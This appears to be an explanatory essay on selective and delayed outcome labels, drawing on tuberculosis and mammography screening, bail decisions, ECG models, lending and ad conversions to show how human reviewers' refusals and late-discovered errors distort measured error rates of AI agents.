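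Macpherson and colleagues found that more than 30% of people who scored above the recommended thresholds but had a negative routine test were later diagnosed with tuberculosis, either from the extra samples or during follow-up. Some of these diagnoses may be new disease, so some of the flags may have been wrong at the time. But a programme that raised its threshold to get rid of "false alarms" would have based that decision partly on laboratory errors.

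A national survey in Kenya suggests that the laboratory standard fails most often for the people X-ray screening is supposed to find, those without a prolonged cough. Mungai, Ong‘angò and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, fitted a latent class model to 61,848 participants, of whom 14.5% had given sputum. The model estimated the sensitivity of the combined laboratory tests at 97% among people who had coughed for at least two weeks, but at 70% overall. Those estimates depend on fixing the tests' specificity at 99%, which the researchers did to help the model reach a solution. That specificity implies that nearly 90 of the survey's 298 positive results were false. If false positives were rarer, the other estimates would change too.

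If 80% of people with tuberculosis give sputum and the laboratory detects the disease in 70% of them, only 56% of cases get a correct label. Testing everyone would raise this only to 70%.

### Finding missed cancers in a registry

Researchers can check negative results in breast-cancer screening without giving every woman a biopsy. Cancer registries record the cancers diagnosed in a region or country, so researchers can look up the women whose mammograms (breast X-rays) were negative. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer, and the earlier negative is then treated as a possible error. If the registry shows no cancer for a woman by the end of the follow-up, her negative result counts as correct.

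Many studies of AI skip this step. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screens. Only seven linked negative screens to a cancer registry, and the other six counted only the cancers that screening had found. (Elsewhere the review credits eleven studies with including interval cancers, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

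Across the 13 studies, screening with AI found 1.01 times as many cancers as ordinary screening. Researchers can make this comparison without a registry if they apply both methods to the same mammograms, because both then have the same cancers to find. A randomised trial also works, because random assignment makes the groups similar. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 244 cancers among 39,996 women, and ordinary screening found 203 among 40,024. But a ratio doesn't measure how many cancers both methods missed, since it would be 1.00 whether each found 95 out of 100 cancers or 60 out of 100.

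The missing follow-up can bias a study in either direction. Most of the 13 studies were simulations in which researchers ran the software on old mammograms that radiologists had already read. If the radiologists had missed a cancer, no biopsy followed. Without a registry, a study would then count the software's correct flag as a false alarm, or its miss as a correct negative.

In live screening, there may be no radiologist's reading to compare with the software's. Some of the designs in the review let the software declare low-risk mammograms normal without anyone looking at them, which removed about 20% to 70% of the reading. A cancer among those mammograms would be found only through symptoms or a later screen. Sossavi and colleagues consider checks for interval cancers a necessary safeguard for such systems.

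Tuberculosis researchers can use health records in a similar way. Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs*, compared the software's scores for 38,961 people in a mobile screening programme with the 87 officially notified cases. In Khayelitsha, Macpherson and colleagues obtained health-service records for 97% of participants. During a median follow-up of 4.6 years, they found 38 more people with tuberculosis, 21 of them through those records.

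It is harder to say which of those 38 the first X-ray should have caught. Half the diagnoses came two years or more after it, and the software's scores predicted them only slightly better than chance. Some of these people probably became ill after the X-ray, which would make their negative results correct. A short follow-up would exclude most of the new disease, but also slow cases that were already present. A registry contains only people who saw a doctor and got the right diagnosis, so someone who recovered, moved away or died undiagnosed would still count as healthy.

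Keter et al. and Chen et al. both recommend giving the laboratory test to a random sample of people whom screening would normally clear. This avoids the wait, but it is expensive when the disease is rare, because the sample must be large to be likely to include a case. If one in 1,000 of Vukuzazi's ineligible participants had tuberculosis, a random sample of 500 would contain no cases about 60% of the time.

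## Bail decisions and blocked actions: when the decision prevents the outcome

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether they would turn up in court if released. The court sees whether a released defendant turns up, but a jailed defendant has no chance to miss the hearing, so researchers can't look up whether they would have. A tuberculosis programme, by contrast, can call back someone it sent home and test them, because whether they have the disease doesn't depend on anyone looking for it.

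*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, uses bail as its example of selective labels, which are outcomes observed only for the cases an earlier decision let through. Many researchers also use the term when some patients never had a confirming test.

A decision can also leave a record that is mistaken for an outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. In 1,429 cases, doctors limited or withdrew life support, or another crisis such as organ failure intervened, before anyone could see whether the patient would recover. Some earlier researchers counted such patients as failed recoveries, so their models largely learned when doctors tend to stop treatment.

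Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Nobody can check these estimates, but with them the team found that models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could give very different probabilities for the rest.

### What the judge knows and the record leaves out

The weighting method from the medical examples would count a released defendant more heavily if judges rarely release people with similar records. It fails when judges also use information that nobody writes down. For example, 200 defendants may have the same age, charge and criminal history, but half arrive with a relative who promises to bring them to court. The judge releases most of that half.

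| | Relative present | No relative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Released | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Released and failed to appear | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Would fail to appear if everyone were released | 10 | 50 | 60 |

On paper, all 200 defendants are identical and each had a 50% chance of release, so weighting counts every released defendant twice and estimates that 28 of the 200, or 14%, would fail to appear. The true rate is 30% overall and 46% among the 100 jailed defendants. An algorithm trained on the released group would predict 14% for the jailed group too. A researcher who trusted that prediction would conclude that the judge was jailing people for no good reason.

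De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when judges use only the recorded facts. For example, judges may jail everyone with a certain kind of record, which leaves no released defendants of that kind to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if they agree because they know something, but if they share a prejudice, the algorithm will learn it.

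### Contraction: using the most lenient judge's outcomes

Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, called contraction, avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done. It takes advantage of the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random and two judges get 100 each. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to appear. A researcher can then compare an algorithm with the strict judge as follows:

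1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows what all of them did.
2. Have the algorithm rank these 90 by risk, using only what was on record at the bail hearing.
3. Remove the 20 with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them. This leaves 70, the same number that the strict judge released.
4. Count the failures to appear among those 70.

If 10 of the 20 removed defendants had failed to appear, 8 failures remain:

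| Who decides | Cases | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 100 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 100 | 70 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 100 | 70 | 8 |

Jailing 20 of the 90 at random would have prevented about four failures. The strict judge's 20 extra detentions prevented about six, and the algorithm's prevented ten. The lenient judge may have used any amount of unrecorded information without spoiling the count, because the court saw what each of the 90 did. (With only 100 cases per judge, the gap between 8 and 12 could easily be chance, so a real study needs far more.)

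The comparison works only if cases are assigned to judges almost at random. If the lenient judge handles shoplifting in the daytime and the strict one handles assaults at night, the difference between 18 and 12 is weak evidence about either judge. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing judges who work in the same court at the same times.

We can also credit the algorithm with the whole improvement only if the judges are comparably skilled. Suppose 27 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants would have failed to appear if released. This judge is unusually perceptive and jailed only ten people, nine of whom were among those 27, leaving 18 failures among the released. A typical judge who jailed ten might have caught five, leaving 22. Some of the low count in the last row would then be due to the judge's skill.

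That row also combines the lenient judge's decisions with the algorithm's. The ten defendants whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail, even if the algorithm would have released some of them. Contraction therefore can't evaluate a release rate above 90%, and it measures the algorithm's own performance poorly if the algorithm and the lenient judge often disagree. It is of almost no use in a court where every judge releases about the same share of defendants.

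The lenient judge's cases also help estimate what share of defendants would fail to appear if the court released everyone. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that the most lenient decision-maker gives the tightest lower bound on this kind of rate. Here, the lower bound is 18% from the lenient judge's cases and only 12% from the strict judge's.

### The New York results and the objections to them

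Kleinberg and colleagues applied these ideas to bail decisions in New York City in their 2018 paper *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They found that stricter judges drew their additional detentions from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than jailing the next-riskiest defendants. In one simulation, replacing the judges' ranking with an algorithm's ranking reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

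Contraction alone can't produce those two figures. The simulated algorithm releases some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what those people would have done, starting from released defendants with similar records. They tested how much the results depended on this step, but the same step went wrong in the example of the relatives. The finding about stricter judges is better supported because it doesn't require estimating missing outcomes.

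Another objection is that judges may not be trying to minimise failures to appear. A judge might release a defendant with a high predicted risk because jail would cause them to lose their job. UChicago Crime Lab (2024), which reanalysed the New York data, points out that what looks like a mistaken prediction may reflect a judge's preferences or information missing from the data. It used an economic framework by Rambachan to test whether a judge's decisions could be consistent with accurate predictions, given the judge's preferences and private information.

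Rambachan analysed 758,027 bail decisions and found evidence that at least 32% of the judges make prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This doesn't show that an algorithm should replace them, since a court still has to decide how to weigh a missed hearing against a person's time in jail.

### What the released cases can settle

Two papers from 2026 examine which quantities researchers can identify, meaning pin down to a single value given enough data, and which they can only place within a range. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, consider a model that is about to move to a new population, when the old population has outcomes only for selected cases. They show that the model's average error in the new population is identifiable under four conditions:

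- Among cases with the same recorded features, selection has nothing to do with the outcome.
- Cases with the same features turn out the same way in both populations.
- Every kind of case had some chance of selection.
- The new population doesn't contain kinds of cases that were absent or extremely rare in the old one.

Each labelled case gets two weights, one for how unlikely it was to be labelled and one for how much more common such cases are in the new population. Suppose staff approve 90% of an agent's small purchases and 30% of its large ones, and that 2% of the approved small purchases and 10% of the approved large ones are wrong. In a department where 80% of proposed purchases are small, the error rate among approved purchases is 2.6%. If blocked purchases would have been wrong as often as approved ones of the same size, the rate for all proposed purchases is 3.6%. It would be 6%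 in a new department where half the proposed purchases are large and the error rate for each size is the same.

If staff also refuse purchases that look odd in ways nobody records, the refused ones are probably worse than the approved ones, and both corrected figures are too low. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that no one can test the first two conditions with the available data. In their experiments on intensive-care records, correcting for both problems came closer to the true error than correcting for only one.

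Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether another algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without treating them less equally. If labels are missing at random and every kind of case has a reasonable chance of being labeled, the best achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness are identifiable. Without any assumption about selection, the data give only a range of possibilities.

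The range can still be enough to decide whether to replace an algorithm. For one common way of measuring accuracy and fairness, Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm one of the best. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A court or company could then conclude that it should switch, even though it doesn't know either algorithm's exact error rate.

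### When the tested patients teach the wrong lesson

Selective labels can also reverse a model's ranking. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this in models that analyse electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained three models on emergency patients who had a cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, within ten days. The models predicted which of these patients would then get a stent or bypass surgery.

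The models ranked catheterised patients fairly well, with AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. Schubert and colleagues then applied them to 65,854 emergency visits after which the patient had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. These patients had no diagnosis to predict, so the researchers checked the risk scores against major cardiac events within 30 days, which followed 12.7% of the visits. The AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing, because patients who had an event tended to get lower risk scores than those who didn't.

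The proposed explanation is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. If a patient's ECG looks normal, a doctor orders a catheterisation only when something else is worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore often ill, and a model given only their ECGs learns to associate a normal trace with disease.

Schubert and colleagues built a simulation of this, in which the hidden form of disease is unrelated to the ECG. For the cleanest ECGs, people with hidden disease have an 81.5% chance of a test and people without it 13.5%, a labelling ratio of about 6. For the most abnormal ECGs, nearly everyone gets a test and the ratio is 1. When hidden disease makes up 70% of cases, the simulation's settings imply these rates of disease:

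| | Cleanest ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the first row perfectly would rank the second in exactly the reverse order. Over the full range of ECGs in the simulation, its AUC among untested patients was 0.38. Weighting the tested patients by their probability of being tested, based on their ECG, didn't prevent the reversal. Weighting by the true testing probabilities did, but those depended on the hidden warning signs, so a hospital without a record of those signs couldn't calculate them.

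The researchers also trained separate models for different heart conditions on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had their arteries examined. They applied these models to the untested emergency patients. The model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often shows on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. The rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the tenth of patients it scored lowest to 30.5% in the tenth it scored highest. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310, and the event rate fell from 34.3% in its lowest-scored tenth to 5.7% in its highest.

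The real data fit the explanation but don't prove it. A cardiac event is only a rough substitute for a missed diagnosis, and doctors may have left some patients untested because they were too frail for an invasive procedure. The angina result may also have a simpler cause. Many of the Chongqing patients without angina had heart attacks with visibly abnormal ECGs, so a model could separate the two groups by treating a normal ECG as a sign of angina.

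### Rules that determine their own future labels

Retraining a lending model on past loans adds a further problem, because the bank sees repayments only from the people it accepted and then uses the new model to choose whom to accept next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows with a small example how badly this can go wrong.

In the loan version of the example, every applicant would repay, but only 10% have a credit history. The model has one adjustable number, for how strongly a credit history counts in an applicant's favour. The bank accepts everyone if that number is zero and only the 10% if it is higher. Those 10% all repay, so retraining on their outcomes pushes the number to its maximum, whereas retraining on everyone's outcomes would have set it to zero. The bank keeps refusing 90% of the applicants who would repay, and each new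 batch of repaid loans seems to confirm the policy.

As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues include the refused applicants in the training data, give each a range for their probability of repaying, and train against the worst case within those ranges. For a simple model, the most that one round of retraining can go wrong this way depends on the share of applicants refused and the width of their ranges. A range of 0% to 100% is always correct but gives little protection. In a lending experiment, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. A bank would still need evidence for its ranges, most naturally from past loans to similar people.

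### Refused actions in an agent's log

An agent's approver or safety filter does what the judge does. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and a reviewer refuses 400 of them:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Refused | 300 | 100 | 400 | 75% |
| Executed | 200 | 9,400 | 9,600 | 2.1% |

Even if the company checks every executed action, it learns only the bottom row and the number of refusals. The 2.1% correctly measures how often things go wrong while the reviewer is there, but it understates the agent's own error rate. A company that used it to justify removing the reviewer would see the error rate more than double. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new way of making decisions come from the old one.

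If a company counts every refusal as an error prevented, its estimate of the agent's error rate will depend partly on how cautious the reviewer is. In this example the estimate would be 6%, which happens to be close to the true rate. But if the reviewer became nervous and refused another 400 correct actions, the estimate would rise to 10%, and the reviewer would seem to have caught twice as many errors. A filter trained on those refusals would learn the reviewer's habits, much as the cardiac-arrest models learned when doctors stop treatment.

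Some refused actions can still be checked. If a reviewer refuses a $40 refund, a second reviewer can use the records to determine whether the company owed the customer $40. As with an unchecked medical test, the answer is still available. But if a reviewer blocks a change to a live database, no record shows whether the change would have broken the checkout page, just as no record shows what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

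Contraction can help where several people approve an agent's actions and a queue assigns the work at random. A company could take the actions that its most lenient reviewer approved, let a proposed filter refuse some of them, and compare the remaining errors with those of a stricter reviewer. This would test the filter only on actions that at least one person had approved. A company that uses a single automatic filter with a fixed threshold can't make this comparison, because the filter applies the same standard to every action.

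Such a filter can also stop itself from improving. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, describe a gate meant to save computing costs. A cheap model predicts how useful each possible step would be, such as a tool call, and an expensive model carries out only the steps that score above a threshold. The results then train the cheap model. The mix of steps in its training data is:

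share in training data ∝ share among all candidates × probability of execution

If the cheap model wrongly gives a useful kind of step a low score, the expensive model never executes it, so no result comes back to correct the score. Wang, Qu and colleagues call these outcome labels missing not at random. Under Rubin's definition they could be missing at random, because only the gate's recorded score determines which steps run. But a step below the threshold has no chance of running, so there are no outcomes from those steps to weight.

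Choosing more randomly among the steps above the threshold doesn't help either. Wang, Qu and colleagues recommend sometimes picking at random from all the candidates, or executing a sample of the rejected ones at a known rate, and then weighting each result by the inverse of its step's chance of execution. They don't know how large that chance must be when the agent and its tasks keep changing, and they consider this the part of their framework most in need of theory.

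### Executing a few refused actions

The same sampling can estimate how many of a safety filter's refusals are justified. Suppose a filter refuses 20,000 of an agent's 100,000 actions in a month, all of them low-risk, such as drafting a calendar entry that the user can delete. The company executes a random 1% of the refused actions, or 200, and finds that 20 are wrong. Each sampled action represents 100 refused ones, so about 2,000 of the refusals were justified and about 18,000 were not.

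If 800 of the 80,000 actions that the filter allowed were also wrong, the agent's overall error rate is about 2.8%, compared with 1% among allowed actions. The filter catches about 71% of errors, but nine in ten of the actions it blocks are harmless. That estimate is uncertain, since 20 errors in a sample of 200 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 15%. The sample still gives the company a reason to loosen the filter for these actions, which data on allowed actions could not have provided, however much the company collected.

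The company should decide whether an action is low-risk based on whether someone can undo it, how much money it can move, and whether it affects anyone outside the company. It shouldn't use the filter's danger score, because if only actions with fairly low scores were eligible, the sample would never include the harmless actions that the filter wrongly rates as very dangerous.

Running even a small share of blocked actions to learn their outcomes is unacceptable when the actions are dangerous. Suppose the filter refuses 1,000 deletion commands a month, 5% of which would destroy data that nobody could restore. Running 1% of the refused commands would mean running ten a month, with about a 40% chance that at least one destroys such data. Ten results are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and collecting enough would destroy more data.

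*AgentBetta* (2026), which describes a way to find out which of an agent's capabilities a task needs, makes a similar distinction. Its procedure repeats successful tasks with fewer capabilities, but never repeats irreversible or harmful real-world actions just for an experiment. Wang, Qu and colleagues do suggest relaxing a gate for irreversible actions, but their concern is a gate that wrongly blocks a useful step. They also add a penalty for the risk of irreversible side effects, which makes the gate less likely to allow such actions and leaves fewer results to learn from.

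A company can instead run a refused deletion on a copy of the database, or ask several experts what would have happened. Running it on a copy shows which records would disappear, but may not show how other live systems would have reacted. Experts can consider those systems, but they may overlook the same things the reviewer did. Like the doctors in the cardiac-arrest study, they are also estimating an outcome that nobody will observe. The company should therefore report these estimates separately from the error rate it measured by executing low-risk actions.

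## Advertising clicks: outcomes that arrive late

Someone who clicks on an advertisement today may still buy the product next week, whereas nobody will ever see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Advertising companies call the purchase, or another step the advertiser wants, a conversion. Under some contracts the advertiser pays only for conversions, so the company placing the advertisements has to predict which clicks will lead to one. It learns from past clicks, but many of them are so recent that the user may still convert.

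The advertising company Criteo has released two months of its click records for research. About 30% of the conversions came within an hour of the click, half came more than a day after it, and 13% more than two weeks after it. The time between an action and its outcome becoming known is called the label delay. Awad and Sengar (2026) point out in *When Does Oversampling Help?* that researchers who test systems on streams of data usually assume no delay, which is rarely true in deployment.

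A user who clicked an ad yesterday and hasn't bought anything may have lost interest or may still buy later. Statisticians call such an observation censored because they know only that the outcome had not appeared when observation stopped. *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls clicks that count as failures now but convert later "fake negatives".

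A click can be labeled a success as soon as the user buys, but no event marks a user's decision not to buy. Companies therefore set a deadline, 30 days in Criteo's data, and count a click as a failure if it hasn't led to a purchase by then. When an agent's errors come to light through complaints, it is the failures that can be labeled early, because a complaint can arrive on any day and no event confirms that an action was correct.

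### Chapelle's model

Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) handles late conversions with two models, one for whether a click ever converts and another for how long the conversion takes. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) sets out the mathematics. Chapelle calculates the probability p that a click ever converts by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the click's features, such as the campaign and the website, into a probability. If the click does convert, its delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, which also depends on the features. The average delay is 1/λ days, and the probability that a conversion takes longer than a days is e^(−λa).

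Each click in the log contributes one term to the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model:

converted after d days: p × λe^(−λd)

not converted after a days: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

A user who clicked but hasn't converted either will never buy or will buy but hasn't yet, so the term for that click is the sum of those two probabilities. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that maximize the product of all the terms. Ordinary logistic regression would use only 1 − p, the probability of never buying, for every unconverted click, so it would underestimate p.

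The same expression gives the chance that a click that has not yet converted will still do so, which is p × e^(−λa) divided by the whole sum. If p is 20% and the average delay is 10 days, that chance is 18% after one day, 8% after 10 days and 1% after 30. The lack of a conversion is therefore almost no evidence of failure after a day, but strong evidence after a month.

The model needs many conversions to work. When Safari and colleagues fitted it to samples of Criteo's clicks, it often failed to converge during the first two weeks of data. Fitting it also took about 42 minutes, compared with five seconds for ordinary logistic regression. The real delays didn't follow an exponential curve very closely. Safari and colleagues got better predictions in two minutes by running the ordinary regression and then correcting it for the conversions still to come.

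### Why a new agent version looks better than an old one

Suppose an agent gets 4% of its actions wrong. People eventually discover every error, after delays that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. The share of errors discovered within a days is then 1 − e^(−a/10):

| Days since the action | Errors discovered | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 50% | 2.0% |
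| 14 | 75% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 95% | 3.8% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 4.0% |

The company now compares the old version's actions from 30 days ago with a new version's actions from seven days ago. The known error rates are 3.8% and 2.0%, so the new version looks nearly twice as reliable, even though the two are identical. A new version with a true error rate of 7.5% would still look no worse than the old one.

In practice the illusion is stronger, because most actions by a version launched last week are less than seven days old. If its actions are spread evenly over the week, people have discovered only 28% of the errors, and the known error rate is 1.1%.

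One way to correct the known rate is to divide it by the share of errors that people should have discovered by that age. For the actions from seven days ago, 2.0% divided by 50% gives the true 4%. If the actions have different ages, the company can add up their expected shares and divide the number of known errors by the total. For example, 7,000 actions spread evenly over the week have an average expected share of about 28%, so they count as about 1,970 fully observed actions. Dividing 79 known errors by 1,970 again gives about 4%.

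If the company only wants to know which version is better, it can compare them at equal age. It takes actions that are at least seven days old and counts only the errors discovered within seven days of the action. Both versions then have a rate of 2.0%. This method requires the date of each discovery but not the delay curve, and the company has to ignore known errors in the old version that were discovered after seven days.

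In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict mortgage defaults, counting every loan that hadn't defaulted yet as a non-default. For loans from the six most recent years, the predicted default rates were typically 59–66% too low. In a further test, correcting for the outcomes still to come reduced the error in the predicted rates by 73% for 1.4 million small-business loans and by 91% for 3.9 million US federal court cases.

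Collecting more data can make things worse for monitoring programs that automatically discard older records when recent ones look different. Yin and colleagues prove that if the labels aren't final, such a program will end up keeping only the newest batch, even when nothing has changed. This happens because the newest batch has fewer known outcomes, and a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect.

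### Combining old and new actions

A log usually contains actions of many ages. Suppose the same agent took 5,000 actions 30 days ago and another 5,000 seven days ago:

| Age of the actions | Actions | Errors discovered in days 1–7 | Errors discovered in days 8–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5,000 | 101 | 89 |
| 7 days | 5,000 | 101 | Not yet known |

Counting silence as success gives 291 errors in 10,000 actions, or 2.9%, which is too low. Leaving out the 4,899 recent actions that nobody has complained about, because their outcomes are still open, gives 291 errors in 5,101 actions, or 5.7%. That is too high, because it keeps the errors among the recent actions and drops the successes.

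The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each action for as long as someone could have observed it. All 10,000 actions were under observation for the first seven days, and people found errors in 202 of them, so 98.0% had no known error after a week. Only the older actions were followed for longer. Of the 4,899 older actions with no known error after a week, people had found errors in 89 by day 30, so 98.2% still had none. Multiplying the two shares gives 96.2%, so people discover an error in 3.8% of actions within 30 days.

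The full method repeats this step at each age when someone discovers an error. It doesn't assume a particular delay curve, which is an advantage over Chapelle's model, but it can't estimate anything beyond the age of the oldest action. Medical researchers use it to estimate how many patients are still alive a given time after treatment, and it can also measure how long agent-written code lasts before someone replaces it.

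Weighting gives the same answer. All 10,000 actions were observed for at least the first week, so each of the 202 errors found in that week counts once. Only half the actions were observed through days 8–30, so each of the 89 errors found then counts twice. The weighted total is 380 errors in 10,000 actions, or 3.8%.

Both methods assume that the recent actions will turn out like the older ones. If the recent half came from a new version, the errors from days 8–30 would all belong to the old version, and the estimate would mix the two versions. Analysing the new version separately doesn't help because, as Yin and colleagues point out, weighting fails when no case in the group has reached the required age. Researchers had the same difficulty with the people in the South African tuberculosis survey who were never eligible for a sputum test.

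### How long to wait

A company can avoid most of these calculations by waiting before it labels anything. Ding and colleagues describe the length of the wait as a trade-off between correct labels and an up-to-date model. A 30-day wait gives nearly correct labels, but the data reflect the users, products and software of a month ago.

Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, tested different windows on about 16 million Criteo clicks. Knowing whether a click had converted within 12 hours removed about 45% of the uncertainty about its final outcome, and knowing this at 30 days removed 98%. For each window, Gaikwad also trained a model on the labels available at its end and compared it with a model trained on the final labels. With short windows, the model trained on the earlier labels had an AUC about 0.02 lower, and weighting closed part of this gap. By 30 days the gap had disappeared.

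An AUC loss of 0.02 is small given that half of the conversions take more than a day, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks clicks. If users who buy late resemble those who buy early, a model trained on early purchases can rank clicks well and still predict less than half the true conversion rate. An agent's owner may therefore be able to use a short window to find the riskiest kinds of action, but can't use it to estimate the error rate.

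In the Criteo test, longer windows could only help, because Gaikwad already had every label and waiting had no downside. In a simulation where early labels were sometimes wrong and waiting left less time to collect data, a medium window worked best.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a system that avoids choosing between the two. It runs at the video company Kuaishou and relies on this relation:

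conversion rate in a short window = conversion rate in a long window × share of conversions that arrive within the short window

One part of the system learns from recent clicks after a short wait. Another uses conversions as they come in, including those from old clicks, to learn the delays. In a live A/B test, the system raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%, and the company then adopted it for all traffic.

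Li and colleagues also had to correct for a bias in measuring delays. The conversions that arrive today come from clicks on many earlier days, and busy days contribute more of them. Suppose an agent's errors take 10 days on average to be discovered, but its use is growing by 10% a day. Because most of its actions are recent, the errors reported today will come from actions taken only about five days earlier on average. A company that used five days as the true mean delay would correct the 2.0% error rate known after a week to only 2.7%, instead of 4%. Li and colleagues avoid this bias by accounting for how many conversions they expected from each earlier period.

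### When people start finding errors faster

Dividing by the expected share and comparing versions at equal age both assume that people discover the new version's errors as quickly as the old version's. Suppose the new version makes fewer errors, 3% instead of 4%, but has a clearer activity page, so customers find errors after five days on average instead of ten. Both methods then make the new version look worse. After a week, its known error rate is 2.3%, compared with 2.0% for the old version at the same age. Dividing by the share expected from the old delay curve gives an estimate of 4.5%, compared with 4% for the old version.

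Yin and colleagues give a similar example for a group of cases whose outcomes arrive 30% faster than usual. Two years into a seven-year period, a standard insurance method would estimate the group's rate at 7% above normal when it was really 10% below.

It would help to estimate the new version's own speed of discovery, but a week of data contains little information about it. These three agents all have a known error rate of 2.0% after seven days:

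| True error rate | Mean delay | Known errors per 10,000 actions after 7 days | Of these, discovered in the first 3.5 days | Known error rate after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.3 days | 201 | 139 | 2.5% |
| 4% | 10 days | 201 | 118 | 3.8% |
| 8% | 24 days | 201 | 108 | 5.7% |

In the first week, the only clue to an agent's true error rate is how the discovered errors are split between the two halves of the week. The agents with true error rates of 4% and 8% differ by only about 10 errors in this split, which could easily be chance, but by day 30 the difference between the agents is obvious.

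Yin and colleagues calculated that an estimate made without knowing the speed would need 58 times as much data to be as precise as one made with the speed known. Their calculation was for one setting, again two years into a seven-year period. Estimating a separate speed for each group did not significantly improve results in any of their four datasets. They conclude that correcting for age matters most and that estimating a young group's own speed rarely helps. For an agent, this means applying the old delay curve at first and treating the result as provisional, especially if the new version also changed how people find or report errors.

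### Warning signs before the labels arrive

While they wait for labels, companies often monitor proxies, measurements that tend to change when performance does. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, lists seven kinds, including changes in a model's inputs and in its confidence, disagreement between models, and complaints or overrides by staff. Another kind extrapolates from the labels that arrive early, which requires the pattern of delays to stay stable.

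Solozobov tested monitors of a fraud model's inputs, scores and confidence on about 590,000 online transactions. When he added random noise to three of the inputs, the monitors reacted in all five monthly periods. He then left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more of the fraudulent transactions as legitimate, until the fraud rate in the last period was 0.2%. The monitors didn't react in any period.

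That failure was certain in advance, since none of these monitors uses the labels, but the danger it represents is real. If a shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 and nobody tells the agent, customers will ask the same questions and the agent will give the same answers just as confidently. The answers will now be wrong, even though the inputs, outputs and confidence all look normal.

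There is little evidence about how well such monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 78 presented a method or tool. Only nine of those 78 evaluated their method or tool in live use, and 45 had no formal evaluation. The review recommends checking proxies by directly evaluating a sample of cases, including cases that the proxy didn't flag.

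A company also can't assume that a check set up for one version will work for the next. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) studied a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers and is meant to leave out the right one at most 10% of the time. When they replaced the model with a weaker one but kept the settings calibrated on the old model, the service left out the right answer 16.4% of the time. Recalibrating on newly labelled questions reduced this to 9.9%.

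### When lateness does no harm

Late labels don't bias an error rate if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes fixed label delays from random ones. If a contractor reviews every action exactly 10 days after it happens, the company has no labels for the last 10 days but has the correct error rate for everything earlier.

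If each review instead takes anywhere from one to 20 days, regardless of the result, about 35% of week-old actions will have a label. Errors and successes are equally likely to be labelled, so the labelling ratio is 1 and the labelled-only rate is correct on average. If large refunds take longer to review than small ones, the company can calculate the rate separately for each size.

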